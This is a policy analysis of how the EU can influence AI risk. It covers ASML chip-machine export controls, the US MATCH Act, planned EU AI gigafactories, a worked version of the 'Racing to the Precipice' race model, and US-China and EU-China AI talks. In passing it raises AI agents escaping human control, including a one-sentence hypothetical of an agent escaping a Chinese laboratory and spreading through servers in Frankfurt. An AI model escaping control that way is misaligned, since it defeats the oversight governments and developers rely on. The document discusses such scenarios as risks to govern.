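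Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, and his lawyers could present even informal contacts between the EU and states as interference in foreign policy. The EU can reduce that risk by leaving state legislation to Americans and discussing only how each side carries out its existing laws. These discussions would still help reduce the risks of loss of control and misuse, because a fault that California finds in a model is usually also present in the version Europeans use.

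## Using control of chip-making machines and building European computing capacity

Chipmakers need machines from ASML, a Dutch company, to produce the most advanced AI chips. The United States can't buy these machines elsewhere, so it depends on Europe for them. Control of the machines is probably Europe's strongest physical influence on AI, but the Dutch government holds most of that control, rather than the EU.

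### Why AI chips need ASML's machines

A lithography machine uses light to print a circuit pattern on a silicon wafer. A finer pattern fits more transistors on a chip, so the chip can do more calculations with the same electricity. Light with a shorter wavelength prints finer patterns. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

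An EUV machine makes light by firing a laser at tiny drops of tin tens of thousands of times a second. Mirrors focus the light, because glass lenses would absorb it. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) names two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, as key suppliers. Only ASML makes the complete machine, as Gore-Langton notes in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026).

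Chipmakers can also print fine patterns with DUV light by exposing each layer several times, but every extra step can introduce errors. SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker, makes Huawei's Ascend 950 AI processor this way. The Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that only about 40% of the chips from this method work, compared with the usual 80%. If a wafer held 60 chips and cost €10,000 to process, each working chip would cost about €417 instead of €208, not counting the extra exposures.

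### Who decides what ASML may sell

Regulation (EU) 2021/821 requires a licence to export anything on the EU's common list of dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses. The country where the exporter is based grants the licence (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021), so ASML applies to the Dutch government. If a sale might harm another member state's essential security interests, that state can ask the Dutch government to refuse it, but the request isn't binding, and the Commission has no vote on the decision.

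Article 9 also lets each country control items that are not on the EU list, for reasons of public security. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, claims that the Netherlands cannot control items outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on dual-use exports. That seems wrong. The Dutch law firm Kneppelhout notes that the items on the first Dutch list of chip-making equipment, in 2023, were not on the EU list.

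The Dutch licences leave a gap because they generally don't cover a machine that goes to another EU country first. If a German owner later wanted to resell the machine to China, Germany could use the Dutch list to require a licence, but only after telling the owner that the buyer might use it in a way that threatened public security.

American rules can also apply to ASML, because the foreign direct product rule lets Washington control some foreign products made with American technology, and ASML develops and makes light sources in San Diego. The opinion article *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, by Amuse on X, describes how the American and Dutch governments have shared control. In Trump's first term, an EUV machine bound for China had too little American content for Washington to block it, so American officials persuaded the Dutch to let the licence lapse. In 2024 the United States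 was licensing two older ASML models, and the Dutch took over the licensing after tightening their own rules.

### Turning a Dutch power into an EU one

The Commission can add items to the EU list only in line with member states' international commitments, such as those under Wassenaar. Wassenaar works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block additions. The Commission has still found some flexibility, and in 2025 it added some chip-making equipment that Russia had blocked from the Wassenaar list.

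To control exports on its own initiative, the EU would have to amend the regulation. A qualified majority in the Council and a majority in Parliament could pass the amendment, although governments would probably object that licences concern national security. The EU would also need an enforcement body because, as CSIS points out, it has no equivalent of the American Bureau of Industry and Security. National rules already differ. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) shows that Ireland, Italy and Sweden require a licence when an exporter merely suspects certain weapons-related uses, while Germany, France and the Netherlands do not.

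The Dutch would have little reason to give up control of licensing if they still suffered most of any Chinese retaliation. An easier arrangement would leave licensing with the Dutch government but have all member states adopt the Dutch control list and share the cost of any retaliation. Spain already controls exports of some chip-making equipment, and Finland controls exports of advanced processors (Lester, 2026, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*). The Dutch now want European support against Washington, so other governments could ask for a say in Dutch licensing in return.

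### Restrictions up to December 2026

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands stops ASML from selling EUV machines to China |
| October 2022 | The United States begins a series of controls on chips and chip-making tools |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands requires national licences for advanced DUV machines |
| September 2024 | It extends them to more DUV machines |
| December 2024 | The United States makes its last substantive update |
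| April 2025 | The Netherlands adds some measuring and inspection equipment |
| April 2026 | Members of Congress introduce the MATCH Act |

The Dutch government gave national security as its reason in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) and described the latest extension in *Klever* (2025). The date of the last American update comes from ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

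The MATCH Act, a U.S. bill that was not yet law in early December, would press allies to stop selling China nearly all the remaining advanced DUV machines. The House version (U.S. House of Representatives, *MATCH Act*, 2026) also seeks a policy of refusing licences to service equipment at certain Chinese plants. If allies did not comply within 150 days under the Senate version, or 240 under the House version, the United States would impose the restrictions itself. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which has passed every year for half a century.

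The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on 30 November that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales* reports that France promised to respond if the law hurt European companies. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch, but none of this amounts to an EU policy on what ASML should sell.

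### What the restrictions have done

The EUV ban has probably had the largest effect. Without EUV machines, Chinese chipmakers waste more of each wafer, and an analyst at the broker Bernstein doubts they can make their circuits any smaller with their current tools.

The DUV controls have worked less well. By one estimate in the Hindustan Times, Chinese factories have more than doubled their stock of DUV machines since the end of 2023, to 340 or more. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, partly because buyers had reason to stock up before the rules tightened. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that two Chinese memory makers have enough machines for three years of expansion. A servicing ban would work sooner, because without ASML's maintenance their output would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months.

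The effect on Chinese AI is harder to measure because developers can also buy foreign chips, smuggle them or rent them abroad. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October. More computing power also doesn't guarantee a better model. According to McNeil's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), France's Mistral can buy American chips freely but has not kept pace with Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek. The controls have therefore probably made AI chips scarcer and more expensive in China without stopping Chinese developers from building strong models.

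Officials also disagree about whether the EUV ban has kept the machines out of China. In June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told ASML that one of its EUV machines might be operating there. ASML denied it, and Šefčovič says there has been "no leakage". An EUV machine weighs well over 100 tonnes and needs constant maintenance, so it would be hard to run one secretly for long.

### Retaliation and substitution

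China can retaliate by restricting exports that European industry needs. In autumn 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, partly because of American pressure. China's response disrupted supplies so badly that Honda had to shut down plants in Mexico, according to CSIS. China also limits exports of critical minerals, and in April 2026 it combined several of its tools for economic retaliation in one set of rules.

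A wider DUV ban would affect much more than AI. China makes about two thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which cars and household electronics use, and it couldn't expand that production without new machines. China would also make fewer memory chips. That could make Europe's own computing plans more expensive, because AI data centres need a lot of memory, and memory prices already rose by roughly 90% in early 2026.

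ASML's finance chief estimates that a full servicing ban would cut its revenue by 14 to 15%, or more than €6 billion of the €44 to 45 billion in sales it expects in 2026. ASML, which has a commercial interest in avoiding tighter rules, says they would speed up the development of Chinese substitutes, and there is some evidence for this. Bernstein estimates, according to the Hindustan Times, that Chinese toolmakers supplied less than 10% of their home market in 2021 but more than 25% in 2026. Since December 2025, China has also required chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers.

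But those figures cover all chip-making tools. According to CSIS, domestic production meets only about 1% of China's lithography needs. The substitution argument is therefore weakest for EUV machines, which are the hardest to copy, and stronger for the simpler tools that China can already make.

### Three ways to use the machines

The Dutch government could align with the US government and refuse China nearly all sales and servicing of deep ultraviolet (DUV) chip-making machines. This might slow Chinese developers, but on its own it would not require anyone in China or the United States to test a model or keep an AI agent under control. It would also be hard to repeat, because Europe would have little of this equipment left to withhold.

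The Dutch and the EU could instead ask for something in return. They could let ASML keep servicing its machines in China as long as China reported serious AI incidents. Servicing is a better offer than new machines, because ASML can suspend servicing but can't take back a machine it has delivered. But China might see the offer as blackmail, and American law might forbid the servicing. A bargain with Washington seems easier. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the MATCH Act with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. He could offer closer alignment with American export controls if the United States joined France's proposed G7 group on testing and incidents. The House version of the act doesn't let the president use its waiver to accept weaker allied controls, so the two governments might have to agree before Congress passes the bill.

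The third use is to help verify an agreement on AI by tracing machines and chips. Machine records give only a loose upper limit on how many AI chips a factory has made. Suppose a DUV machine makes 4,800 exposures a day and each AI chip wafer needs 40. The machine could process 120 wafers a day, which at 24 working chips per wafer would yield about a million chips a year. If the factory claimed to make only 200,000 AI chips and use the rest of the machine's time for phone chips, the machine's records alone could not disprove the claim.

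Chip records are more precise. If manufacturers had sold a million AI chips to a country but inspectors found only 900,000 at declared sites, the inspectors would know to look for the other 100,000, which would be enough to train a frontier model. The EU could start by sharing export records with other governments and asking ASML what it can tell about factories' output from its maintenance data. Banning ASML from servicing machines in China would end its visits to factories there and cut off much of that information. Because of this and the risk of retaliation, it seems better to keep the EUV ban but license servicing case by case.

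### Seven gigafactories

Europe has little AI computing power. In 2025 the United States had roughly three quarters of the world's known AI supercomputing capacity, China about 15% and the EU about 5%. The Commission wants to build seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for training and running AI models. McNeil reports that they are supposed to have at least 100,000 advanced chips each, and to more than double the capacity of the EU's network of 19 AI centres. Four of the seven would be smaller and might have fewer chips, since Rzeczpospolita's *Europa zbuduje siedem gigafabryk AI. Polska chce zgarnąć jedną z nich* gives their minimum as three times the power of Jupiter, a German supercomputer with about 24,000 AI chips.

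Most of the roughly €30 billion is still uncertain.

| Source | Planned | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU budget | €5 billion | About €1 billion available; the rest depends on the 2028–2034 budget |
| Member states | €5 billion | 18 states have pledged about €3 billion |
| Companies | €20 billion | Bids were due by 12 November |

The EU budget figure comes from Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, and the national pledges figure comes from Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. The Dutch government said in March that it had no room in its budget.

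Even the full €30 billion, about $34 billion, is small by American standards. Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year, and American spending has grown since. If the EU doubled its capacity while everyone else tripled theirs, its share would fall from 5% to about 3.4%.

Bidders have doubts about demand too. The sites must split their capacity equally between training and running models, but industry experts told Fakti.bg's source that only about 30% of demand is for training. The schedule also looks optimistic. The sites are to be chosen in early 2027, and the first phase should open within 18 months of that. A data centre in Poland takes 49 months on average, and about half of that time is spent waiting for permits and other decisions.

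The gigafactories would reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud companies more than its dependence on American technology, because the chips will still be American, as Stan points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026). The US government could therefore still hold up deliveries.

### Whether European capacity lowers risk

Experience suggests that computing power isn't the main requirement for gaining expertise and a seat in international talks, though supporters of building European capacity hope it will bring both. Britain's AI Security Institute gained early access to frontier models through its testers' skill and companies' goodwill. The Dutch got meetings in Washington because of ASML, but those were about trade, and a government that wants to discuss AI safety still has to raise it.

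Testers need some computing power, but far less than developers. Reserving 2% of one gigafactory for the AI Office and national institutes would give them 2,000 chips. At an assumed €35,000 each, these would cost €70 million, about 0.2% of the programme. The EU can therefore get much of the safety benefit without building seven sites.

The sites could also help a European developer compete with the leading AI companies, since a centre with 100,000 chips could train a model above the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold in about three days. For now, that developer would put little pressure on the leading companies, because Mistral is so far behind them. Its models could still increase misuse, particularly if it published the weights of a dangerous one.

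There is better evidence that having a domestic AI developer makes governments less willing to regulate. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties on general-purpose AI models in the AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead. France wanted to protect Mistral, a French developer. The duties survived, but in 2025 Mistral was among the companies that asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act. Public investment could add to this pressure, because governments that had paid for a gigafactory would want its customers to succeed.

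Some researchers would prefer a joint public laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the physics centre near Geneva that European states run jointly. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed one in 2025 that would cost at least €30 billion in its first three years. A public laboratory would have no shareholders pressing for an early release, and it could give Europe experts in how frontier models behave during training. But if it tried to match the leading companies, governments would probably press it to keep up. CERN also publishes its results, whereas a laboratory with a dangerous model would have to keep the weights secret while serving many governments.

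A laboratory that tested other developers' models and worked on safeguards would cost much less and would not add another competitor. It could use the reserved share of a gigafactory, and the AI Office could borrow its staff. The Commission could also use the gigafactory contracts to require operators to report every training run above 10^25 FLOP and to let researchers test monitoring devices on the chips. Europe could then test inspections at these sites before asking the United States or China to accept them. The Commission plans to choose the winning bids in early 2027, so it has only a few months to add these conditions.

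## Judging whether the EU eases or worsens the race between the United States and China

A European laboratory that caught up with the leading developers could increase AI risk even if it were equally careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows why with a simple model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. The model also helps judge other EU actions, because it separates the effects of hostility between competitors, the number of competitors, and what they know about each other.

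### Why a leader cuts corners

Each team in the model has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety is also its chance of success, so a team that wins with a safety of 0.3 has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

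Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2, and their enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.3, its score would fall below 1.2, and the other team could win by dropping nearly all its precautions. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, and the risk is 70%.

If their enmity were only 0.5, the leader could choose a safety of 0.6. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.3 to it, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. It would therefore have no reason to cut its safety that far, and the risk would fall to 40%.

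To get the average risk, the paper draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. If each of n teams with enmity e knows only its own capability, the risk of disaster is:

1 − nμ / ((n + 1)(ne − e + 1))

This holds as long as μ is at most ne − e + 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is 1 − 4/6, or 33%, for two teams and 1 − 6/12, or 50%, for three.

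If all the capabilities are public and μ is at least e, the risk is:

1 − μ / (e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1)μ^n)

This gives 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 42%, for two teams and 1 − 1/2 + 1/32, or 53%, for three.

| What the teams know (μ = 2) | Risk with two teams | Risk with three teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | 0% | 33% |
| Only their own | 33% | 50% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% |
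| Everyone's, with an enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 | 23% | 32% |

These percentages aren't forecasts, and the directions of the effects have exceptions too. Three teams are safer than two if teams know only their own capability, enmity is 1 and μ is above about 5. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat two rivals than one. Publishing capabilities can also lower the risk when skill matters little and enmity is low, for example from 78% to 67% for two teams with μ and enmity both at 0.5.

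### Where real competition differs

The model has one race and one winner, but several companies release AI systems of similar ability within months of each other, and a company that comes second can still earn billions. Companies therefore have less reason to take risks than in the model, unless they or their governments believe that the first very powerful system would give its owner a permanent advantage.

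Safety work also doesn't always slow a team down. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* objected that developers need some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world. A bank, for example, won't buy an agent that deletes its records. This argument is stronger for ordinary reliability than for rare disasters, which a customer may never see.

The United States isn't a single team either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with each other as well as with Chinese companies, so a rule that affects only American developers can still reduce some of the rush. The model also assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous its choice is, whereas executives and officials disagree widely about the danger. Finally, the model leaves out agreements that governments can make and verify, which the paper itself recommends as a way out of the race.

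### Common rules, published results, a competitor and mediation

The original model has no regulator, but a minimum level of safety is easy to add, as the same LessWrong reader suggested. The two teams below again have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and an enmity of 1.

| Rule | Winner and its safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leader, 0.3 | 70% |
| Both teams must reach 0.4 | Leader, 0.7 | 30% |
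| Only the leader must reach 0.4 | Second team, just under 0.1 | Just over 90% |
| Only the leader must reach 0.2 | Leader, 0.3 | 70% |

When a minimum safety level applies to both teams, the leader ends up safer than the rule requires. With that minimum in place, the second team's score can't exceed 0.8, so the leader can choose a safety level of 0.7 and still win. But a demanding rule that applies only to the leader lets a reckless rival win, and one that requires no more than the leader already does has no effect.

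The AI Act is formally a common rule, because it also applies to Chinese developers that sell in Europe. It would become one-sided if the AI Office concentrated on the American companies that signed the Code of Practice and reported incidents to it. The office should therefore test Chinese models on the European market as thoroughly as American ones. For the most careful developers, the Act probably resembles the last row for now, because many of its duties formalise what they had already promised to do.

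Published test results can intensify a race. If they show that a rival is only slightly behind, the leader has a reason to take fewer safety precautions. But the information in the model concerns capabilities, and information about danger can have the opposite effect. For example, for the teams with an enmity of 0.5, letting the leader win is worth 0.3 to the second team. The second team will try to win if it wrongly believes that its rushed system would be 60% safe, but will hold back if a joint test shows that the system would be only 10% safe.

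The EU should therefore be most willing to publish incidents, failed safeguards and repairs that worked. Results from tests of hacking ability are harder to handle, because a high score reveals both a danger and a lead. The public repository proposed in the Paris Call could list whether a model crossed an agreed threshold, while testers kept the exact scores private. This would add little to the current race, because companies already advertise their scores on ordinary benchmarks. Armstrong and colleagues point out that too much secrecy can also make trust and agreements harder to build.

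A European competitor raises the risk only if it comes close to the leaders. When capabilities are public, the leading team responds only to the team in second place, so a team in third has no effect. Mistral is not yet close enough to raise the risk. The paper's argument supports merging teams, so by its reasoning a European government that wants a frontier model would do better to join an existing project than to start another.

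Mediation works by lowering enmity. In the first table, halving enmity between two teams that know each other's capabilities reduces the risk from 42% to 23%, whereas removing the third team reduces it from 53% to 42%. Mediation is also the action the EU is least able to carry out alone, since the United States and China both have to want its help, and they are already talking without it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

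In late September 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Washington to set up a Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean advanced AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House promised a meeting by November.

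The proposed agenda covers some of the gravest risks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could deal with AI agents that nobody can control and with non-state groups gaining cyber and biological weapons capabilities (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). On 10 November he said he also expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

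Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). This agreement is broader than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it is one official's account, and it doesn't specify which actions count as major or how either side would verify compliance.

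But that same week, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. At the Shenzhen summit itself, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A warning channel may reduce hostility between the two countries a little, but new chip restrictions probably increase it.

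It isn't clear whether officials also held the separate session that the White House had promised. Trump and Xi should meet next at December's G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

The EU is not part of these talks. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, argues in The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) that the United States and China could end up managing incidents without the EU, while the EU regulates products it doesn't make. For example, if an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and spread through servers in Frankfurt, China might warn the United States but not the EU.

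The EU could more realistically aim to receive warnings than to join the negotiations. The two governments could send the EU the alerts they send each other without giving it any say over the agenda, and the AI Office could offer its own warnings in return. The United States may refuse, as it refused France's G7 group. The EU can also ask China, which could warn it about an incident in a Chinese laboratory without American permission.

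### China's organisation and its contacts with the EU

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025. Its stated aims are international cooperation and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no EU or G7 country, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out. Serbia, a candidate for EU membership, is also a founder.

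By November China had ratified the agreement and the number of founding members had reached 38, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post that relays a Foreign Ministry briefing. The ministry said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and on helping poorer countries build their capacity to use AI. At the organisation's first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics (Tehran Times, *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*), which suggests it doesn't have one yet.

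WAICO could still matter for safety because many of its members will use Chinese models and will need people who can recognise and report a dangerous failure. If the organisation let outsiders attend, the EU could send observers and offer test materials and a common incident form without endorsing China's wider aims. Joining would be a much bigger step, and would place the EU alongside Russia and Belarus in a body that China leads. China has also invited the United States to join, although UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* describes WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative on chip and AI supply chains.

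Direct contacts between the EU and China are mostly about trade. On 8 and 9 October Šefčovič and his Chinese counterpart discussed hybrid cars, rare earths and export controls, and The Brussels Times' *EU-China trade talks grapple with tariffs, rare earths, and export controls* (2026) mentions no result on AI safety. The two officials agreed to expand their export control dialogue and to warn each other before putting companies on control lists. They could easily take up a similar promise to warn each other about AI incidents in their video call in January or at their next meeting in March 2027.

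AI safety came up in September at a round table of EU and Chinese economic and social councils in Hangzhou. *China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung* (2026) reports that participants wanted closer cooperation because no country could manage the risks alone. These councils only advise their governments, so they couldn't commit the EU to anything. Chinese state media have also published calls for cooperation, such as Beijing Review's *Why EU-China Must Team Up on AI Governance* (2026). China has an obvious interest in drawing Europe away from American chip controls, but a shared list of emergency contacts could still be a good idea.

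Soares reports that Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who led its work on the AI omnibus, said "we have to start talking to people that we don't agree with", including China. Fellow member Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, wants the EU to convene a global forum with the United States and China.

The EU has an advantage as a host because it has no lead in AI to protect. García Herrero notes that Amodei paired his call to slow frontier AI development with one for tighter export controls to preserve democracies' lead, and that China's Foreign Ministry dismissed this as fearmongering. A European proposal could avoid that suspicion if it set the same requirements for both sides. But China won't see Europe as neutral while the Netherlands withholds ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines. The EU would probably do better supplying evidence and draft rules than judging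 between the two countries.

### Whether the EU matters for catastrophic risk

People who work on catastrophic risk argued about this before the AI Act became law, partly on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with limited resources. In January 2022 MathiasKB argued there, in *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories*, that the answer depends on how AI develops. If dangerous systems arrive as products that companies sell and improve over years, the EU can set conditions for selling them. If a company builds one in secret and uses it internally first, rules about the European market may come too late. The Hugging Face break-in is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

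The case that the EU eases the race starts with the size of its market. The developer in the earlier example earns €6 billion a year, spread evenly, including €1 billion from the EU. If the EU demanded a three-month pause before each worldwide launch, complying would cost the developer €1.5 billion, so it would leave the EU market instead. If Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea made the same demand and together accounted for another €1 billion of its sales, leaving all five markets would cost €2 billion and the developer would wait. But if rivals used the pause to take another €1 billion of its sales, complying would cost €2.5 billion and the developer would leave. An alliance therefore needs both a large market and rules that apply to the rivals.

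The second argument is legal precedent. García Herrero concedes that the AI Act already contains much of what Amodei has asked for, including model evaluation and incident reporting. California and New York have similar duties, whether or not the AI Act inspired them. Even if nobody in Washington wants such rules today, a government that suddenly needed them after a disaster could draw on a version already tested in Europe.

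The third is alliances with middle powers, countries that are rich and skilled but can't match the United States or China alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), by Adrien Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that such countries pool their resources to build advanced AI together, which would add a team in the race model. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, instead proposes that they agree on a ban and jointly press the superpowers to join, which would impose a common minimum. The ban is better for slowing the race, if the superpowers yield to the pressure. The joint project might still give middle powers bargaining power, while increasing competition.

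Lionel Laurent of Bloomberg calls such alliances unstable by nature and notes that the EU's trade agreement with Canada is still awaiting ratification (column summarised in Adevărul's *Europa riscă să ajungă „aperitivul” din meniul lui Trump și Xi*). He thinks the EU will have no influence unless it develops its own AI, and may just have to apply whatever Washington and Beijing decide. Kokalari made a similar argument in the European Parliament. The EU's leaders haven't always shown much interest in AI. When they discussed it in Dublin in November, Latvia's prime minister said on arrival that there were "much more important things" (Antena 3's *Inteligența Artificială ar putea provoca apocalipsa*).

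The sceptics are right that Europe has too few frontier developers to change much directly. But ASML and Britain's AI testers show that a government can gain access in other ways, and having the fifth-best model be European might not add much.

The fear that rules slow only careful developers is more serious, because it would mean the EU worsens the race. Customers do switch between models. According to García Herrero, American models' share of the text that passes through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, fell from around 70% to nearly 30% in a year, while cheap Chinese models gained. Regulation is an unlikely cause, because the price gap is large. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens (the units of text that models process), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs $5. Nobody has shown that European safety rules caused a comparable shift.

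| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the EU market changes frontier development | A developer delays a launch worldwide because of an AI Office finding | Developers keep launching elsewhere and bring the model to Europe later |
| EU law is a useful precedent | Drafters in Congress or Beijing adopt an EU duty and credit European experience | Both powers write rules from their own sources after an incident |
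| Middle powers can act together | Several of them block the same model until it passes the same test | Each makes its own deal for access to American models |
| Influence requires a European frontier developer | The EU gains access to talks only after a European model catches up | Its testers or market gain it access first |
| EU rules slow only the careful | Signatories of the Code lose months to EU duties and less careful rivals overtake them | Signatories lose little time, or rivals adopt the same tests |

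On the evidence up to early December 2026, the EU probably has little effect on the rivalry between the two governments, which mostly react to each other. It has more influence on competition between American companies, because they all want European customers and one regulator can require the same precautions from each. The last row is the easiest to check for these companies. The AI Office could ask every signatory how many days its EU duties added to each launch, and compare the answers with the release dates of developers that ignored the Code.
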